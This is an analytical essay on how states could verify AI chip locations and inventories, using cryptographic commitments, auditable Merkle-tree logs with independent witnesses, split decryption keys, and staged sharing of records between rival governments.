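*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a system that links the commitments for each warhead into a chain, adding one for every movement or inspection, so that a state could not quietly rewrite an early entry. The state would also attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true, such as that a warhead has not moved to a forbidden place, without revealing the data behind it. For chips, an operator might prove, without naming any chip, that every one on its register had passed that month's check. The research team showed a prototype of the warhead system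 to the US State Department in 2023.

These methods can prove that a record is unchanged, but not that it was true when someone wrote it. Perry argues that the United States and Russia keep accurate warhead databases because an error could mean a lost weapon, and because foreign intelligence could expose a false database. This argument is weaker for chips, since an owner who has sold some to a smuggler has a strong reason to keep a false inventory.

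States may also distrust each other's hash functions. Both papers recommend combining two, so that the commitment holds if either is secure. Perry's system uses an American function and a Russian one. Philippe and colleagues add that states should renew old commitments with a new function if doubts arise. There would probably be time to do this, since cryptographers expected the older SHA-1 function to fail years before anyone broke it in practice.

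### A log that outsiders can audit

A commitment protects one record, but an operator with thousands of them could still remove some or insert others later. Web certificates pose a similar problem. Browsers trust a website because a certificate authority has vouched for its key, so a careless or dishonest authority can vouch for an impostor. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, describe public logs of the certificates that authorities issue. Website owners can search these logs for certificates they never requested, which makes false certificates hard to hide, though it doesn't prevent them.

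The log uses a Merkle tree. The log's operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root.

Laurie and colleagues give an example with seven entries. To prove that the log contains the fourth entry, the operator supplies three hashes: one for the third entry, one that covers the first two, and one that covers the last three. The checker combines these with the hash of the fourth entry and should get the root. The operator can also prove that it has only added entries. If the log had four entries yesterday and has seven today, the operator supplies one hash covering the three new entries, and combining it with yesterday's root must give today's. Doubling the number of entries adds only about one hash to a proof, so proofs stay short as the log grows.

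An operator could keep two logs and show each to a different audience. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that users must treat the log as a trusted third party, which rival states would refuse to do. States could catch the deception by comparing the signed roots they receive. If the operator has signed two different roots for the same number of entries, the signatures prove that it keeps two versions.

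Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes how independent witnesses can make this comparison routine. A witness remembers the last root it signed, and signs a new one only after the operator proves that the new log extends the old one. Under the specification *tlog cosignature*, users can require signatures from several witnesses before they trust a root. If users required signatures from five of seven witnesses, two versions of the log would need ten signatures in total, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. At least three would also have to refuse to sign to stall the log.

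A witness receives only roots and short proofs. It never needs to read the entries and doesn't judge whether they are true. A government could therefore let a rival act as a witness at little risk.

Witness networks are still small. Transparency.dev counted 15 devices held by trusted custodians, all in a network that one team, TrustFabric, operates. Transparency.dev says more independent operators would strengthen the system. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda says newer logs already protect users better than the web's logs do against a log showing different versions to different users.

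### Splitting the key to the stored records

A public commitment stops an operator from altering a record but not from losing it. Once the record is lost, the hash proves only that something existed. To guard against loss, the operator could give an outside body an encrypted copy on the day of each check, and several parties could hold shares of the decryption key. A large enough group of them could open one record by each contributing a partial decryption. Nobody would have to assemble the whole key, so the other records would stay closed.

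Requiring every share of a key for decryption is risky. The International Association for Cryptologic Research split the key for its 2025 election among three trustees and needed all three to decrypt the result. One lost his share, and the association had to annul the election, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The association then decided to require only two of the three shares in future, Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results* reports.

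For chip records, the operating state, a rival and a neutral party might each hold one share of the decryption key. If opening a record required all three shares, the operating state could block any request. If two shares were enough, the rival and the neutral party could open any record against the operating state's wishes, so it would have to trust the neutral party to refuse requests that the agreement did not allow.

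The operator might also deposit an encrypted file of meaningless data. To catch this, the log could include a hash of each encrypted file, and the key holders could decrypt a few randomly chosen files every month.

### One disputed chip among 10,000

Suppose country A starts checking 10,000 exported chips on 1 January 2027. No treaty exists yet, but A wants to be able to prove later what it found.

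1. A numbers the chips from 1 to 10,000. It publishes a separate commitment to each chip's row in the register, which holds the serial number, public key, owner and declared site.
2. Every day, A takes a new number from a public random number generator and sends it to the chips as their nonce. Each chip signs it with its measurements.
3. A makes a record for each chip with the evidence, the manufacturer's signed answer on certificate status, the timings and the verdict. If a chip does not reply, the record states this. A then hashes each record with a secret random number.
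4. A adds the 10,000 hashes to its log in the order of the chips' numbers. It signs the new root, and witnesses in several countries check and sign it.

Each root is 32 bytes long, so a year of roots takes up about 12 kilobytes. The private records, at 20 kilobytes each, would come to 73 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary disk.

In 2029, a new treaty body hears an allegation that chip 4,711 was not at its declared site on 1 March 2027. That was the 60th day, and 59 days of 10,000 entries came before it, so the chip's entry must be number 594,711. The treaty body then checks the record as follows:

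1. A reveals the chip's row in the register, its record for that day and the secret random numbers for both. To prove that the record was in the log, it supplies at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A similar proof covers the row.
2. The treaty body recomputes the root and compares it with the one that the witnesses signed on 1 March 2027.
3. It repeats the attestation using the certificates, reference values and certificate status from that day.
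4. It examines the timings and recalculates the distances.

If everything matches, the chip signed the evidence after the day's random number appeared and before the witnesses signed the root. A could not have backdated the record or changed it since. The treaty body learns nothing about the other 9,999 chips.

The fixed order also prevents A from logging both a pass and a fail for the same chip and later revealing whichever suits it.

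The chip signed the evidence but not the timings, so the timings are less certain. A could have written down a false time, or recorded no reply from a chip that had replied. But A would have had to lie in March 2027, without knowing which chip anyone would ask about two years later.

The treaty body could also check chips at random. If A had lost or falsified the records of 100 chips for a given day, opening 50 of that day's records would have about a 40 per cent chance of exposing at least one. Opening 300 would raise the chance to about 95 per cent.

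A's log reveals how many chips A checks. To hide the number, A could reserve 50,000 places in the log each day and fill the unused ones with commitments to empty records, much as the North Korean grid hides the number of sites.

### Which early choices can software change later?

The table lists six early choices, starting with the easiest to reverse.

| Early choice | Can a software update change it? | What else a change would need |
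|---|---|---|
| Where chips send their evidence | Yes, unless the address is in permanent memory | The maker's signature, if the address is in the firmware |
| Who supplies the random number | Yes, on the verifier's side | The operator's agreement to use outside numbers |
| Contract terms on reusing data | No | New agreements with customers |
| Confidentiality law | No | A vote in the legislature |
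| Keys fused into the chips | No | New chips, though a second party can certify the existing keys |
| Deletion of records | No | Nothing can restore them |

An H100 can already sign a challenge built from several states' numbers, but a future design might accept only numbers that the maker had signed. Another state would then need the maker's agreement to challenge the chip, and the maker would also have to sign any firmware update that removed the restriction.

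Contracts take longer to change because the operator must persuade its customers. Nvidia's privacy notice does not list sharing data with a treaty body among its purposes for collecting device data. New terms could allow this, but customers might reasonably insist that the old terms still apply to data already collected. The same question would arise under laws on the confidentiality of export filings.

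Aarne and Petrie point out that a maker's choice to build security functions deep into its own processors is also hard to undo, and that governments will struggle to require other makers to copy those functions. A treaty that covered several makers might then have to work with several incompatible kinds of evidence.

The register also has to start early. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that simpler methods of checking location require tracking chips from the factory onwards. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could perhaps still verify the locations and owners of many chips already in use. Those checks would show where a chip is now, but not where it has been since it left the factory.

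Keeping the records would take little storage. If 4 million chips, roughly what Nvidia shipped in 2023, each produced a 20-kilobyte record a day, they would fill about 29 terabytes a year. Approved foreign data centres already keep inventory logs, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could require them from more companies. If the Chip Security Act passes, BIS could also require companies that use attestation to keep the evidence the chips produce, so that it could be shared later.

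### Does a national system rule out a shared one?

A national system could make a shared one impossible if three things were true:

1. Rival states refuse to let their chips report to another government's verifier.
2. Customers who dislike the checks buy chips that do not have them.
3. The operator benefits from being the only one who can see the records, and will not give that up.

By the time states wanted a treaty, the checks would cover only the operator's allies, and the operator would refuse to open them to anyone else.

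China's reaction to the H20 supports the claim that rivals would refuse. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that a new operator might not end the distrust. They mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and think very suspicious states might accept only a design they had helped to create. However, this distrust concerns who designed the chip, so China would have the same reason to suspect an American chip even if the United States had never run a verifier. States can also reverse a refusal, as the Soviet Union did when it dropped its opposition to IAEA inspections.

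There is less evidence about customers. In the Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*, Kit Conklin of the risk-management company Exiger writes that earlier proposals for geofencing and kill switches met strong resistance from industry, partly over the possible effect on foreign sales. This is evidence only of what sellers feared. The companies that marketed alternatives to the Clipper chip in the 1990s are a better precedent, but American AI chips are harder to replace than an encryption device. Fleet Intelligence had few users compared with the millions of GPUs Nvidia has sold, but Nvidia has not said whether other customers refused it or didn't need it. China is moving to its own chips, but it also has other reasons, including American export controls.

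The operator's reluctance to share the records may be the most serious obstacle. Conklin supports the Chip Security Act and presents it as a way for American companies to export more chips without losing sight or control of them. An official who shared this aim would have little reason to give Beijing a copy of the records. Giving one to allies would fit the aim better, and Conklin calls the Act a model they could follow.

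But the operator may want information that it cannot get alone. A register of American exports does not cover Chinese-made chips in Chinese data centres. If Washington wanted to check those chips, it could offer access to its own records in return.

Avellar and Grunewald see export checks as an opportunity to test methods that later AI agreements could use. For example, the checks could show how often a compliant chip fails to reply, or whether landmarks can be used to distinguish chips in Malaysia from chips in China in daily use. These results would be useful because Avellar and Grunewald based their effectiveness ratings on judgement, not experiments.

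The export tests would leave out the hardest part of a treaty, which is that the opponent could be the government that controls the data centre, the network and the police outside. The opponents Avellar and Grunewald consider are brokers, companies that hide behind front businesses, and well-funded buyers with links to a state. Export checks also involve only one verifier, so they would not show how rivals handle a disagreement. BIS could learn more by letting a second country check the same evidence during the trial.

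Others might argue that a shared system will start only after a national one. Aarne and Petrie expect early versions of their guarantee processor to be improvised for particular chips, perhaps without trying to win international trust. An international body would form later and quickly adopt an interim standard based on whatever technology existed. American reactor inspections developed in a similar order.

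Shared custody does not always have to start with a national system. Argentina and Brazil created a joint inspectorate, and the test-ban network was multinational from the beginning. Chips differ because the maker has to write the firmware and certify the keys, and it may do little of this until a government requires it. The Chip Security Act could therefore speed up the technical work that a shared system needs. Aarne and Petrie warn that commercial designs often have weak security because companies hurry to release new chips, so a system that started with the Act would be quicker to build but harder for rivals to trust.

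A national system therefore does not always rule out a shared one. It is more likely to do so if its operator deletes the evidence and promises customers permanent secrecy, because the operator would then have little left to share even if its government later decided to.

### Opening the records in stages

A government could begin by publishing only commitments instead of sharing everything at once. Most states have been reluctant to declare their nuclear warheads, so Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, looked for steps that states could take early. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how a state could act without a treaty partner. In one case study, a state promises to limit its deployed missiles and regularly shows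 that some silos are empty. Public random number generators help to choose the silos, and satellites observe them.

BIS or Nvidia could do the same with a daily root. This would cost almost nothing and reveal no customer data. But the operator could no longer rewrite its records, and a record it opened years later might show that it had ignored a failed check. Outsiders would gain little if the operator never opened any records.

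Next, the operator could give another party a read-only copy of the records, perhaps starting with verdicts and encrypted evidence and adding the register later. Investigators would lose some secrecy and customers some confidentiality, but a delay of, for example, 90 days would give investigators time to follow a shipment before the other party saw the failed check. This stage is harder to reverse than publishing commitments because the operator could stop sending new records but could not take back the copies it had already sent.

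An ally with a copy of the records could also do some of the analysis. Conklin expects BIS to receive millions of data points a day from location checks and says the agency would need more staff to monitor them.

A neutral co-verifier would receive the evidence at the same time as the operator, add its own random number to the challenge and reach its own verdict. Conklin suggests a similar partnership between BIS, a chip company and a trusted third party acting as monitor. He intends the partnership to settle disputes between industry and government, so the monitor would probably be an American organisation or one that Washington chose, whereas a rival state would want a say in the choice.

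The operator would still decide what to do about a failed check, but it could no longer ignore one quietly, because it would have to explain any disagreement with the co-verifier or openly end the arrangement. Nvidia would also have to let the co-verifier use its reference values and certificate status for this purpose.

Joint verdicts would take the most control from the operator, because the other verifiers could outvote it. Rivals would need a quorum that gives neutral states the deciding votes. BIS might have to accept a pass for a chip it believed had been smuggled, or lose the right to declare a failure alone. It could limit the risk by keeping its own checks in reserve, as the United States did when it suspended its reactor inspections but kept the right to resume them. It could also use joint verdicts only for the treaty and keep deciding export licences on its own.

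Rivals would probably ask for equal treatment at this stage, if not earlier. The United States would then have to let foreign verifiers check chips in its own data centres, including those of its leading AI companies. Huizenga's amendment exempts US data centres.
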